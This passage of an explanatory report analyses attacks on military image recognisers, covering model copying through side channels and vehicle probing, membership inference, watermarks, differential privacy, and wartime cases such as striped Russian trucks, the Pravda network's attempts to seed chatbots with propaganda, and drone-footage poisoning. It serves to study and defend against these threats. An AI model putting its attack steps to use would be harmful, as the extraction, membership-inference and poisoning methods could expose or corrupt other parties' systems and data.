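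- *TPUXtract*, from researchers at North Carolina State University, measured emissions from Google's Edge TPU, a commercial chip for running networks on small devices. It recovered the settings of each layer with 99.91 percent accuracy, but not the weights.
- *Cache Telepathy*, by Mengjia Yan and co-authors, needed no probe. Their program ran on the same processor as the target and observed its use of the cache, a small fast memory. This narrowed the possible designs of a VGG-16 network to 16.

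None of these devices was military. A drone's processor runs other tasks that disturb the measurements, and it may have shielding. But an enemy with a captured drone can spend weeks on the measurements and buy the same commercial chip to practise on. Even learning the model's layout without its weights helps the enemy choose which surrogate model to train.

Smith and Ingram (2025), of the US nuclear-weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that attackers with access to the computer system often find ordinary cyber attacks more practical than mathematical attacks on the model. They also note that developers often reduce the precision of a model's parameters before putting it on a small device. A file stolen from the device may therefore differ slightly from the version on the developers' servers, but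 it is the version that an evading vehicle has to fool.

### Sending out vehicles

An enemy without a captured device has to query the recogniser by driving vehicles past it, as in the armoured-vehicle example. Starck and colleagues suggest in their Modern War Institute article that the enemy could eventually develop its own version of the system this way.

The laboratory figures make such a copy implausible. Raj and Varma's attacker needed 5,000 queries to copy a simple classifier. At ten vehicle passes a day, 5,000 queries would take 500 days, and the other side would probably retrain its model before then. Each pass also gives the attacker at best one uncertain yes or no, while Li and colleagues' attacker received every box, label and confidence score.

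Finding the cues that lead to detection takes far fewer passes. Suppose a recognised tank draws a visible response on 60 percent of passes, and an unrecognised one on 10 percent, perhaps because someone saw it. The enemy covers the barrels, makes ten passes, and decides that the cover works if no more than three draw a response. If the cover has no effect, the chance of wrongly deciding that it works is:

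0.4¹⁰ + 10 · 0.6 · 0.4⁹ + 45 · 0.6² · 0.4⁸ + 120 · 0.6³ · 0.4⁷ ≈ 5.5 percent

If the cover works, the chance of wrongly rejecting it is about 1.3 percent. The enemy could test eight cues separately in 80 passes. If hiding one particular cue is enough to prevent detection, the enemy could instead cover half of the remaining cues in each test and find the right one in three tests, or 30 passes. The chance of a mistake along the way would be at most 16 percent. The enemy could use remote-controlled vehicles or decoys to avoid losing crews.

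These numbers are small because the enemy starts with a short list of ideas it can put into practice, whereas someone copying a model has to learn how it responds to every kind of picture. But the list may leave out the cue that matters. A recogniser may also combine several cues, so that hiding any one changes little.

The responses are also hard to interpret, since an operator or a radar, rather than the model, may have spotted the tank. The enemy would need many passes just to estimate the 60 and 10 percent that the example assumes. The other side could also deliberately hold its fire. Lifeboat Foundation's *SABER Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025), a description of DARPA's programme, notes that researchers have typically tested model stealing under tightly controlled conditions, which a battlefield does not provide.

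The enemy may not need to distinguish the model's effect from that of the people and sensors around it. If covering the barrel reduces attacks, the cover is useful whatever the reason. That finding would be a poor basis for computing an adversarial patch, but a reasonable guide to ordinary camouflage and decoys.

### Defences

Researchers have proposed ways to prevent and detect model copying. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that attackers can fool many of these defences, and that others work only under specific conditions. Most of the defences assume that the model is an online service, so they only partly protect a military recogniser.

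#### Fewer queries and coarser answers

Limiting queries makes a model harder to copy, as the difference between 15,000 and 50,000 queries in Khaled and colleagues' experiment shows. But a limit that stops one attack may not stop another, since Raj and Varma achieved higher agreement on a different task with 5,000. A query limit on a drone would have to allow for normal use, in which the model may process 5,000 video frames in a few minutes.

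In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments on simple models, attackers needed 20 to 50 times as many queries when the model returned only a label. Returning only labels gives less protection against attackers who start from a good public model, as Raj and Varma's 94 percent result shows. *D-ADD* (2025) also cites an attack that made accurate copies from labels alone.

Li and colleagues suggest randomly lowering the confidence of some correct detections so that an attacker discards them. They concede that this could affect legitimate users. A soldier who relies on the recogniser might overlook a real tank. Starck and colleagues describe the same conflict between protecting a model and serving its users in military missions, which may require many queries and graded answers.

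#### Watching for suspicious queries

An online service can look for unusual behaviour by its users. One method, PRADA, checks whether a user's successive queries have the statistical distribution expected of normal use. Other methods count submitted pictures that are unlike those the model was built for. Khaled and colleagues note that these methods miss some attacks and use extra computing power. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) finds similar weaknesses in defences that record past queries to stop black-box attacks.

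Monitoring is even harder on the battlefield. The vehicles an enemy uses to probe a model look like its other vehicles, and a captured drone no longer sends data to its owner. Analysts might still notice tanks repeatedly passing the same drone, with small changes to their appearance between passes.

#### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden behaviour that a copy inherits, which lets the owner recognise the copy. The owner usually plants a harmless backdoor in the model and later checks whether a suspected copy responds to the same trigger. Khaled and colleagues describe a method that alters the answers to no more than 0.5 percent of queries. *Bounding-box Watermarking* (2024) extends watermarking to object detectors.

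Watermarks don't always carry over to copies of a model. Li and colleagues argue that their attack defeats watermarks because the copies learn too little about the target's decision boundary, though they did not test this. Szyller, Duddu and colleagues found in *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal* (2021) that existing watermarks did not extend to models that convert one kind of image into another.

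A company can use a watermark as evidence in court, but such evidence is of little use against an enemy army. The watermark could still have intelligence value, because if a captured enemy system responds to it, the owner learns that its model has leaked and can replace the model.

#### Protected hardware and control of devices

Encrypting the stored model protects it while the drone is switched off, unless the enemy also recovers the key. A tamper-resistant chip can add protection by keeping the key and the decrypted weights inside and erasing them when someone opens it. Designers can reduce side-channel leakage with shielding, or by making timing and power use less dependent on the data, which makes the system somewhat slower and increases its energy use.

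None of this stops an enemy from showing pictures to a captured drone that still works. Its makers could require regular authorisation from the operator, but the drone would then fail whenever jamming cut the link. They could instead let it run for a fixed time after losing contact, so that jamming would not disable it at once and the enemy could make only a limited number of queries.

Starck and colleagues recommend strict accountability for fielded devices such as drones and smart goggles, and letting only authorised users see a system's outputs. With strict accountability, the owner of a captured device knows which model the enemy may now have, and can switch to a spare model, as RAND proposes, or retrain before the enemy has time to develop and distribute a countermeasure.

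## Experiments on detecting whether an image was in the training set

An enemy that captures a working image recogniser can also try to find out which pictures it was trained on. Experiments on public data sets show that an attacker can identify some training pictures with confidence. But nearly all of these experiments test whether one exact picture was in the training set, while an army with a secret weapon would want to know whether the other side had any pictures of it.

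### Why a model reveals its training data

Membership inference works because a network usually labels its training pictures more accurately and confidently than new ones. A large gap is a sign of overfitting. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, measured how such gaps help an attacker. They used a Google service to train models that sorted customers into groups by what they bought. Half of the records they tested came from the training set, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

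With two classes, the model was 99.9 percent accurate on training records and 98.4 percent accurate on new ones, and only 50.5 percent of the records the attack flagged had been in the training set. With 100 classes, accuracy on new records fell to 65.9 percent and the attack's precision rose to 93.5 percent. A model with more classes must store more information about its training data, and it gives the attacker more numbers to examine. A model that recognises only a few kinds of vehicle may therefore reveal less about its training images.

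Overfitting only partly explains how much a model reveals about its training set. One of the Amazon models that Shokri and colleagues tested was more overfitted than the Google model but revealed less. How easily a picture can be detected also depends on how unusual it is. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual pictures to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and compared models trained with and without each one. The unusual pictures changed the models' answers more than ordinary ones did, and pictures with random false labels had the largest effect. A network can label an ordinary picture from what it learned from other pictures, but it has to memorise an odd one. The first few photographs of a new weapon could be odd enough to be easier to detect in a training set than the thousandth photograph of a T-72.

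### The shadow-model attack

The original shadow-model attack by Shokri and colleagues has four steps:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data and trains several shadow models.
2. The attacker runs each shadow model on its own training records and on an equal number of new ones, and marks the outputs "in" or "out".
3. The attacker trains another classifier, the attack model, to tell the "in" outputs from the "out" outputs.
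4. The attacker queries the target with the record in question and runs the attack model on the answer.

With 100 shadow models, the attack had a median precision of 71 percent on a CIFAR-10 network trained on 15,000 pictures. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it reached 97 percent against a network trained on 29,540 pictures. It found almost all the training pictures in both cases. But the two networks labelled only 60 and 20 percent of new pictures correctly, so they were far more overfitted than a recogniser an army would deploy.

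An attacker who lacks data similar to the training set can sometimes generate it. Shokri and colleagues started with random shopping records and changed them until the target model classified them with enough confidence, which took an average of 156 queries per record. Shadow models trained on these records gave an attack with 90 percent precision overall, but less than 10 percent for a few classes that were rare in the target's training data. The researchers warn that the method may not work for high-resolution images, so a military attacker would probably need real or simulated images from a similar sensor.

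Later versions of the attack needed fewer resources. *ML-Leaks* (2018) used one shadow model and reached 95 percent precision and recall on a CIFAR-100 network. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) reports that an attack using a simple threshold was nearly as accurate as the original.

### Why average accuracy is misleading

Carlini and colleagues tested the simple loss threshold on a CIFAR-10 network that labelled 92 percent of new pictures correctly. On equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right 60 percent of the time. But among the 1 percent of pictures with the lowest loss, which should be the most likely members, it was right only 48 percent of the time. Among the 1 percent with the highest loss, it always correctly identified the pictures as non-members.

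An enemy could use this attack to show that some images were not in the training set, but not to confirm that a particular image was. Researchers therefore now report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 percent.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues designed their likelihood-ratio attack for this stricter measure. For CIFAR-10 they trained 256 shadow models, each on a random half of the data, so that every picture was in the training sets of half the models. This gave them the two score distributions that the attack compares for each picture, one from models trained on it and one from models trained without it.

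Besides the picture itself, they queried the target with mirrored and slightly shifted copies, because developers often train on such copies. This raised the true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 5.6 to 8.4 percent. The comparison below uses the same kind of target for every attack:

| Attack | Members found, CIFAR-10 (%) | Members found, CIFAR-100 (%) | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
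| One loss threshold for all pictures | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.4 |
| Original shadow-model attack | 0.3 | 1.6 | 59.6 |
| Separate threshold for each picture | 1.7 | 7.4 | 56.3 |
| Likelihood ratio | 8.4 | 27.6 | 63.8 |

The "members found" columns show results at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The third attack has the lowest average accuracy but finds far more members than the two above it.

Each CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train, so training 256 in sequence would take about 26 hours. Shadow models of a modern object detector would take much longer. A version of the attack that needs less computation uses only models trained without the target image, so the attacker can train them before knowing which image to test. It still identified 7.1 percent of the training images on CIFAR-10.

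The attack still works when some guesses about the target are wrong. The true-positive rate fell only from 5 to 4 percent when the shadow models had a different ResNet design from the target's. The rate did not change when the shadow models' training images did not overlap with the target's, but it fell when the images came from a different source. An enemy would therefore have more trouble obtaining suitable images than guessing the network's design.

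Carlini and colleagues also tried the network's gradients, which an attacker can compute from a stolen copy. Gradients improved the average results but did not help at low false-positive rates. For this attack, a captured recogniser is therefore useful mainly because the enemy can query it without limit and read its scores.

#### Tests under less favourable conditions

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) is still the benchmark for newer methods, but *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) argues that earlier tests overstated its strength. The target models were overconfident on their training images. Testers also often set the attack's threshold using the target's own training data, which a real attacker would not have, and assumed that half of the candidate images were in the training set.

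Their own attacker was still well equipped, with 256 shadow models and data from the same source as the target's. But it had to set the threshold from the shadow models alone, and at most 10 percent of the candidates were members. The target models classified everyday objects, traffic signs and shopping records. The developers of these models used standard measures against overfitting, such as training on altered copies of the pictures, and in some tests started from a pre-trained network.

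These measures weakened the attack considerably and made the target models more accurate. Pre-training weakened the attack further. With thresholds taken from shadow models, the actual false-positive rate often differed from the intended one, and the attack's precision fell from nearly perfect to much lower.

The set of pictures that the attack flagged at very low false-positive rates also changed greatly from one training run to the next. Jebreel and Sánchez cite an earlier comparison of six attacks in which, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, fewer than 40 percent of the pictures flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both. An enemy that ran the attack once on a captured model could not tell whether a second run with new shadow models would flag the same picture. The ranking of pictures by likelihood ratio was more stable, so the enemy might still learn which ones to investigate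 further.

### Large models and misleading comparisons

Membership inference is harder on large language models, whose training usually covers each text only once or a few times. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Michael Duan and co-authors found that most attacks barely beat guessing on models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training text is public.

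They also found that some earlier attacks succeeded because the member and non-member texts differed. WikiMIA, a widely used test, takes its members from older Wikipedia articles and its non-members from articles about events in 2023 or later. A program can separate many of them by the dates they mention, without querying any model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), by Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, showed that simple methods that never used the model did better than the attacks on several published tests.

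*OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) found the same fault in tests of large vision-language models. It introduced a collection in which members and non-members were alike apart from membership, and the best attacks fell to about the level of guessing.

Jamie Hayes and co-authors ran a stronger test in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), using the likelihood-ratio attack on language models with up to a billion parameters. The attack beat guessing, but under practical conditions a random text from the training set scored higher than a random one from outside it less than 70 percent of the time. Many decisions about individual texts varied so much between training runs that they were no better than a coin toss.

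An enemy that compared photographs of its new weapon with old photographs of familiar tanks would repeat the WikiMIA mistake. Any difference in the recogniser's scores might come from the weapon's unfamiliar shape or a newer camera, rather than from whether the photographs were in the training set.

### Object detectors and overhead imagery

Far fewer experiments deal with object detectors. Yeachan Park and Myungjoo Kang attacked several in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models* (2020). A detector returns a varying number of boxes, which an ordinary attack model cannot take as input, so they drew the predicted boxes on a blank image and trained a network to predict membership from the drawing. The attack worked on common detector designs, but they tested it on everyday photographs.

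Published tests on satellite or aerial recognisers are hard to find, and there appear to be none on SAR recognisers. The results above are a poor guide to how such tests would turn out. Military data sets are small, which encourages memorisation, but their few classes and plain backgrounds make new images easy to label. This narrows the gap the attack exploits between the model's performance on training images and on new ones.

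### Would an enemy learn that its weapon had been photographed?

In the secret-weapon example from Starck and colleagues, the enemy learns from the recogniser that the other side has pictures of its new weapon.

But the standard attack requires the exact picture. If a satellite or drone took it, the enemy almost certainly doesn't have a copy. The attack is more practical if a spy stole the pictures from the enemy's own files, because the enemy then has the originals. If the enemy had given each office a slightly different version, a positive result might point to the source of the leak.

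In most cases, the enemy would have only its own photographs of the weapon and would want to know whether the training set contained *any* picture of it. In *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022), Anshuman Suri and co-authors tested whether a training set contained any of a particular person's data. Their attacks worked very well without the exact records, although the attacker had to know whether the set contained data from a handful of other people. *Face-Auditor* (2023) tested whether face-recognition systems had been trained on a particular person's pictures, with up to 99 percent accuracy. Neither paper dealt with vehicles, and a face recogniser learns to distinguish individuals, whereas a target recogniser usually groups all vehicles of one type together.

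Testing many pictures of a weapon makes it easier to detect whether a recogniser was trained on it. Suppose that training raises the recogniser's score for a new picture of the weapon by half a standard deviation. If the enemy accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it will detect the training only about 0.5 percent of the time from one picture. The standard deviation of the average score over 25 pictures is a fifth as large, so the same rise equals 2.5 standard deviations and the enemy will succeed about 28 percent of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because this calculation assumes that the scores vary independently, whereas a recogniser that is good at launchers in general would score high on all 25 pictures.

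The enemy could also try property inference, which aims to discover a general fact about the training data. Carlini and colleagues mention a classifier trained on Bitcoin logs that revealed whether the machines behind the logs had certain security patches. To learn whether a captured recogniser was trained on pictures of a particular weapon, the enemy would train some recognisers with such pictures and others without, then test which group the captured recogniser resembles. But the patches affected much of the training data, whereas a new weapon might appear in only a few pictures out of thousands.

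#### When the label gives the answer

An enemy that captures a recogniser may not need these attacks to learn whether its training set included images of a new weapon. If the recogniser has a separate label for the weapon, the enemy can find it in the list of labels. If the enemy can't read the list, it can run the recogniser on a photograph of the weapon and check whether it returns that label.

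A general answer such as "missile launcher" reveals less. Shokri and colleagues point out that any useful model gives correct answers about things outside its training set, so the recogniser's answer may be based on the weapon's resemblance to older launchers. The enemy could check by training its own recognisers on data that excludes the weapon. If these classify it as a lorry, the captured recogniser's training data probably included some information about the weapon.

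Even a correct name doesn't prove that anyone photographed the weapon, because the recogniser's makers could have trained it on simulated images based on intelligence reports. Either way, the enemy learns that the other side knows what the weapon looks like, which is what it wanted to find out. The outcome that Starck and colleagues describe is therefore plausible, though the enemy is more likely to reach it through an ordinary query than through membership inference. The enemy would have to use a captured copy of the recogniser, since driving a secret weapon past a drone in service would expose the weapon.

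### Defences

#### Reducing overfitting

Measures that reduce overfitting often make a model both more accurate and harder to attack. Shokri and colleagues tried L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large parameters to the training loss:

λ · (θ₁² + θ₂² + …)

Here θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the parameters, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the shopping records, λ = 0.001 raised the model's accuracy from 66 to 72 percent and lowered the attack's from 92 to 77 percent. At λ = 0.01, the attack's accuracy fell to 53 percent, close to guessing, but the model's accuracy dropped to 63 percent.

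Starting from a pre-trained network also reduced leakage in Jebreel and Sánchez's tests. However, in the Sandia National Laboratories slides *An Overview of Training Data Security Vulnerabilities*, Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta (2019) advise developers not to use other people's pre-trained networks. They also warn against using other people's code, because training code with a hidden backdoor could store training data in a model's parameters for an attacker to read out later. A military developer could get the benefit of pre-training with less risk by pre-training its own network on unclassified pictures.

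#### Hiding the scores

The likelihood-ratio attack uses the model's probabilities, so an obvious defence is to return only the label. In tests by Shokri and colleagues, this lowered attack accuracy from 92 to 66 percent on shopping records and from 83 to 73 percent on hospital records. The attack still partly worked because the model made different mistakes on members and non-members.

Christopher Choquette-Choo and co-authors developed stronger methods in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021). One gradually alters a picture until the model's label changes. Training pictures tend to withstand larger changes, so the size of the change can replace the missing confidence score. This takes many queries per picture, which would matter little to an enemy with a captured device. The method matched the average accuracy of attacks that use scores, but Carlini and colleagues considered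 it an open question whether label-only attacks also work at low false-positive rates.

#### Differential privacy

Regularisation and hidden scores come with no guarantee against a better attack. Differential privacy does. Let M be a training method that includes randomness, and let D and D′ be two data sets that are identical except that D contains one extra picture. The method is differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible models:

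Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε limits how much one picture can change the odds, and δ is a small allowance for failure. (This ε has nothing to do with the pixel limit in evasion attacks.) Now let S be all the models for which an attack would declare the extra picture a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

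true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, no attack can find more than about 0.27 percent of the members. The likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4 percent of them on the unprotected CIFAR-10 network. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the formula's upper limit exceeds 100 percent, so it guarantees no protection at that false-positive rate.

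Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing the training procedure. They limit how far each picture can move the parameters in one step, a process called clipping, and then add random noise. Carlini and colleagues measured the cost on CIFAR-10:

| Clipping limit | Accuracy without noise (%) | Accuracy with noise of 0.2 (%) | Accuracy with noise of 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.0 | 73.9 | 36.9 |
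| 5 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 43.3 |
| 1 | 61.3 | 62.8 | 61.3 |

With the looser clipping limits, very small amounts of noise made their attack no better than guessing, even though ε was far too large to prove that the model was protected. Developers who accept protection without proof can therefore keep more of the model's accuracy, but they rely on nobody finding a stronger attack.

Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that differentially private training reduces accuracy more for groups with few training examples. The many pictures of a common tank push the model's parameters in a similar direction, so together they outweigh the noise added during training. A handful of pictures of a new launcher may be too few to outweigh it.

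The guarantee covers one picture at a time, which is a problem in the secret-weapon example if the training set contains several pictures of the weapon. For ten pictures, e^ε becomes e^(10ε), and δ grows too. With ε = 1, that factor is about 22,000, which is too large for the guarantee to hide the weapon's presence in the training set. To protect all ten pictures together at ε = 1, the developers would have to train with ε = 0.1.

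But differential privacy strong enough to hide that the developers had the ten pictures would also keep the recogniser from learning much from them. Suppose that without the pictures, only 1 percent of training runs would produce a model that reliably identifies the weapon. The guarantee applies to every set of models, including the set that identifies the weapon, so adding the pictures could raise this to at most about 2.7 percent, if δ is negligible.

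#### Keeping classified images out

Starck and colleagues expect armies to manage the risk mostly through policy, including by deciding when to train on classified data, and which kinds and how much to use.

An army could, for example, train its drones' recogniser only on unclassified pictures and keep a second model, trained on the secret ones, on a guarded server. An enemy that captured a drone would learn nothing about the secret pictures. But the drone would be no better at finding the new weapon unless it could send its images back to the server, which jamming might prevent. The army could add the weapon to the drones' model once war began, when recognising it might matter more than hiding that the army knew what it looked like.

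## What has been seen in war and in deployed systems

Most of the public evidence from war concerns evasion and captured hardware, because these are easier for outsiders to observe. Anyone can photograph a vehicle in a strange colour scheme, and an intelligence agency can display the parts of a drone it has captured. Planted training pictures and queries to a captured model leave little for outsiders to see.

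### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In 2026, as Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, pictures emerged of Russian trucks covered in black-and-white stripes. RFE/RL compares the stripes to the "dazzle" paint once used on warships. The drones include the US-made Hornet. Its software may flag an object in the video, an operator selects a target, and the drone then attacks it on its own. Some experts think the Hornet can also find and strike targets without human help. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, says a person authorises every strike.

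The stripes could interfere when the software looks for vehicles or when the drone homes in. They should matter least when the operator chooses the target, since a person can easily see a striped truck. Their effect on homing depends on how the drone follows its target. A tracker can follow a selected group of pixels without recognising a truck, and strong contrast might even help it. The Hornet's tracking method is not publicly clear.

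Forest-green paint and the letter Z, which marks many Russian vehicles, would be obvious cues for a recogniser trained on ordinary pictures of those vehicles. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that dazzle patterns would affect a detector's performance if its training data contained none. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin gives the same explanation and thinks the dazzle paint may work better than many people realise.

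UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* reports that Ukrainian analysts see practically no sense in using dazzle paint against machine vision. They point out that navies developed it to mislead optical rangefinders, which work on different principles, and that it worked only for large ships at long distances. But De Cubber's argument requires only that striped trucks look unlike the training pictures, whatever the paint did for ships.

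Novak (2026) reports a more serious doubt about the paint in *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila*, an article in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list. Human operators still take part in the key decisions, so they may spot trucks that the software misses. The paint would then help most when one operator oversees several drones and has little time to watch each video.

Neither side appears to have published hit rates for striped and plain trucks. Brave1's spokesman said Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but he would not discuss specifics. RFE/RL also describes a truck with a swirling black-and-white pattern. The Russians may have changed the design because Ukraine had adapted to the stripes, because the stripes never worked, or because another unit preferred swirls.

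### The repainted tank

The striped trucks are the closest real counterpart to an example from Starck and colleagues, in which a tank's owners repaint it in woodland colours to hide it from a recogniser trained on desert camouflage. The trucks show that an army facing AI-assisted drones will change its vehicles' colours, but not that a recogniser then misses the vehicles.

Some effect is plausible, since Woo and Lee showed with random roof patches that an unfamiliar surface can disturb a detector even if the pattern was not computed to fool it. But they tested only one type of detector, on edited pictures of cars.

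Broad stripes should also remain visible at greater distances than fine patterns. With the simulated camera used by Shrestha and colleagues, a stripe 30 centimetres wide covers about seven pixels at 30 metres, two at 100 metres and one at 200 metres. Beyond that, the stripes merge into grey, while an eight-metre truck seen from the side is still up to 28 pixels long. The drone's camera would then show a grey truck, which is less unusual than a striped one.

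De Cubber also explains that Ukraine can't simply make its recogniser accept any paint scheme, because military and civilian vehicles share the roads under attack. Developers who train a model on military buses do not want it to report school buses. Repainting can defeat a model that relies on colour, but without colour the model may have little else to separate an army truck from a civilian one of the same make.

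#### Unfamiliar paint and computed patterns

None of these reports describes anyone using a model to compute the stripes. The designs also vary, which suggests improvisation, since someone with a computed pattern would want to copy it exactly.

An army that uses unfamiliar paint needs only a rough idea of what the other side's training pictures look like, not a surrogate model. The paint may affect any model trained on similar pictures, but the army cannot calculate whether a new scheme will work. It has to guess, or compare losses between painted and unpainted vehicles.

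The defences against dazzle paint and computed patterns also differ. Humphreys says a recogniser would need retraining on thousands of pictures of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint and make further retraining necessary. Developers could retrain faster by digitally adding stripes to pictures they already have. Adding many other colour schemes at the same time would teach the recogniser to depend less on paint. This retraining would protect less well against a computed pattern, because an attacker who obtained the new model could compute another pattern against it.

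Retraining could even make the Russians' striped trucks easier to find. If every striped truck in the new pictures is military, the recogniser may learn that stripes mark a military vehicle. It might then also mistake civilian lorries with striped markings for military ones. This is the red-star problem again, and it can arise without anyone trying to poison the data.

The repainted-tank example is therefore plausible against a recogniser with narrow training data and little human supervision, but only until its developers retrain it. Unlike stripes on a truck, woodland paint on a tank in a forest also helps hide the vehicle from people.

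### Tyres and painted decoys

In 2023, images showed valuable Russian military aircraft parked with tyres on their wings, which puzzled observers. RFE/RL reports that a year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a discussion of AI targeting that the tyres make it difficult for many computer-vision models to identify a plane.

Moore's statement carries weight because her command uses such models, but she gave no detection rates and was speaking about models in general, not about a missile that had failed to recognise a Russian aircraft. Her explanation fits the evidence on unfamiliar appearance, since the tyres break up the smooth surface and outline of the wing and few training pictures would contain anything similar.

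A parked aircraft is easier to protect with tyres than a moving truck, because nothing has to stay attached at speed. But an enemy can also aim a missile at its coordinates, so the tyres would help only if the missile, or the software that chose the target, had to recognise the aircraft in an image.

Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete. These outlines should cause false alarms rather than the misses expected from the tyres. They can reproduce a shape seen from above in visible light, but they have no height, cast no shadow and produce little radar echo. Sensor fusion should therefore work better against them than against striped trucks, which are real vehicles to every sensor. RFE/RL doesn't report that any missile struck one of the outlines.

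### Attempts to influence training data

#### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov describes a study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that found that the network had made a coordinated attempt to get AI models to reproduce Russian disinformation. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cite web addresses associated with the network.

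These citations do not prove that the network poisoned the chatbots' training data. Many chatbots search the web while preparing an answer and can cite a page that was never in their training data. In that case, their makers can stop the problem by blocking the site. If training on the text has changed the model's parameters, blocking the site will not undo the change. Researchers could turn off web search and ask the same questions again, but even a false answer would not show that it came from the network, since other sites publish the same claims.

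The Pentagon uses commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform, so propaganda in those models could reach military staff. The experiment with 250 poisoned documents does not show how much text it would take to make a model repeat propaganda, because propaganda, unlike a rare trigger phrase, competes with large amounts of accurate text on the same subject. A chatbot that repeats propaganda is also poor evidence of how vulnerable image recognisers are to poisoning.

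#### Combat footage

Recognisers for drones can also learn from material found online. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a team that used the company's Claude models to write software for a drone swarm. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded it onto circuit boards.

According to CNA's *Russian team ‘misused’ Claude AI to train a killer drone* (2026), a commentary by the doctoral researcher John Heckman, the developers were probably freelancers in Russia and began work in May. They trained their targeting software on Ukrainian combat footage scraped from the internet, which they sorted into "enemy" and "friendly". The software could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human confirmation. Heckman notes that Anthropic does not identify the source of the footage, which could be military Telegram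 channels or archives kept by journalists and researchers.

Other developers use such footage openly. Heckman reports that OCHI, Ukraine's system for collecting drone video, holds well over 2 million hours. Enabled Intelligence, the company with the NGA labelling contract, says it packaged more than half a million hours of Ukrainian drone footage into a data set that it sold for training military AI.

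An attacker might be able to poison a model through scraped footage. Ukraine, for example, could film vehicles with a chosen mark, post the videos where Russian developers are likely to find them, and wait for the mark to enter their training data. This would be clean-label poisoning, as with the red stars.

However, the poisoner could not control which videos the developers chose, how they cropped them or what else they collected. A hundred hours of staged video would also be only 0.02 percent of a half-million-hour data set, well below the shares that worked reliably in the CIFAR-10 tests. A small team that scrapes a few hundred clips would be easier to influence, because one popular channel might supply many of them.

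Neither Anthropic nor Heckman reports that anyone tampered with the footage, and none of these accounts identifies a military model that an enemy has poisoned. Public confirmation would be unusual because someone would have to find the planted data, show that it changed the model and be willing to disclose both. An army that discovered poisoning in its recogniser would have strong reasons to repair it quietly, and a successful poisoner would want to keep the backdoor hidden.

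### Captured drones and copied models

#### Hardware recovered in Ukraine

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone then in use on the Sumy front. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency's claim that the drone can search for and select targets autonomously. The drone's computer combines an Nvidia Jetson Orin module with a board from the Chinese company Leetop. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the V2U also carries a downward-facing laser sensor and has reportedly flown in groups of two to about six.

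Jetson computers are small commercial devices that can run neural networks, but a drone can use one for other work. According to Calibre Defence, the V2U could use its camera and computer to compare the view below with images loaded before the flight, which would let it navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals. The publication says the drone's ability to find targets by itself depends on how well its makers trained the models.

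Ukrainian intelligence has found Jetson computers in other Russian weapons. UNITED24 Media reports one in a downed Shahed drone, but calls its AI capabilities only "potential". OECD's *Nvidia AI Microcomputer Found in New Russian Missile* (2026), an automatically generated summary, reports a Jetson Orin in the C-71 "Monochrome" cruise missile and infers from this that the missile uses AI.

These accounts identify chips, boards and suppliers, which helps with enforcing sanctions. They include no recovered model parameters, lists of target labels or tests of a working recogniser. The captures confirm that enemies obtain hardware capable of running a recogniser, which is one of the conditions for direct model theft. It is unknown whether Ukraine has extracted a model from this hardware. If it has, disclosing this would encourage Russia to retrain its models and protect the next version better.

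#### Stolen drone software

Anthropic describes a more complete theft by hackers it tracks as GTG-20006. It considers their activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group linked to the Russian state. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system.

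They then spent several days reverse-engineering the system and learned its architecture, its list of hardware parts, which suppliers it depended on and details of an unannounced product. Anthropic does not say whether the kit contained a trained recogniser or whether the hackers recovered its parameters.

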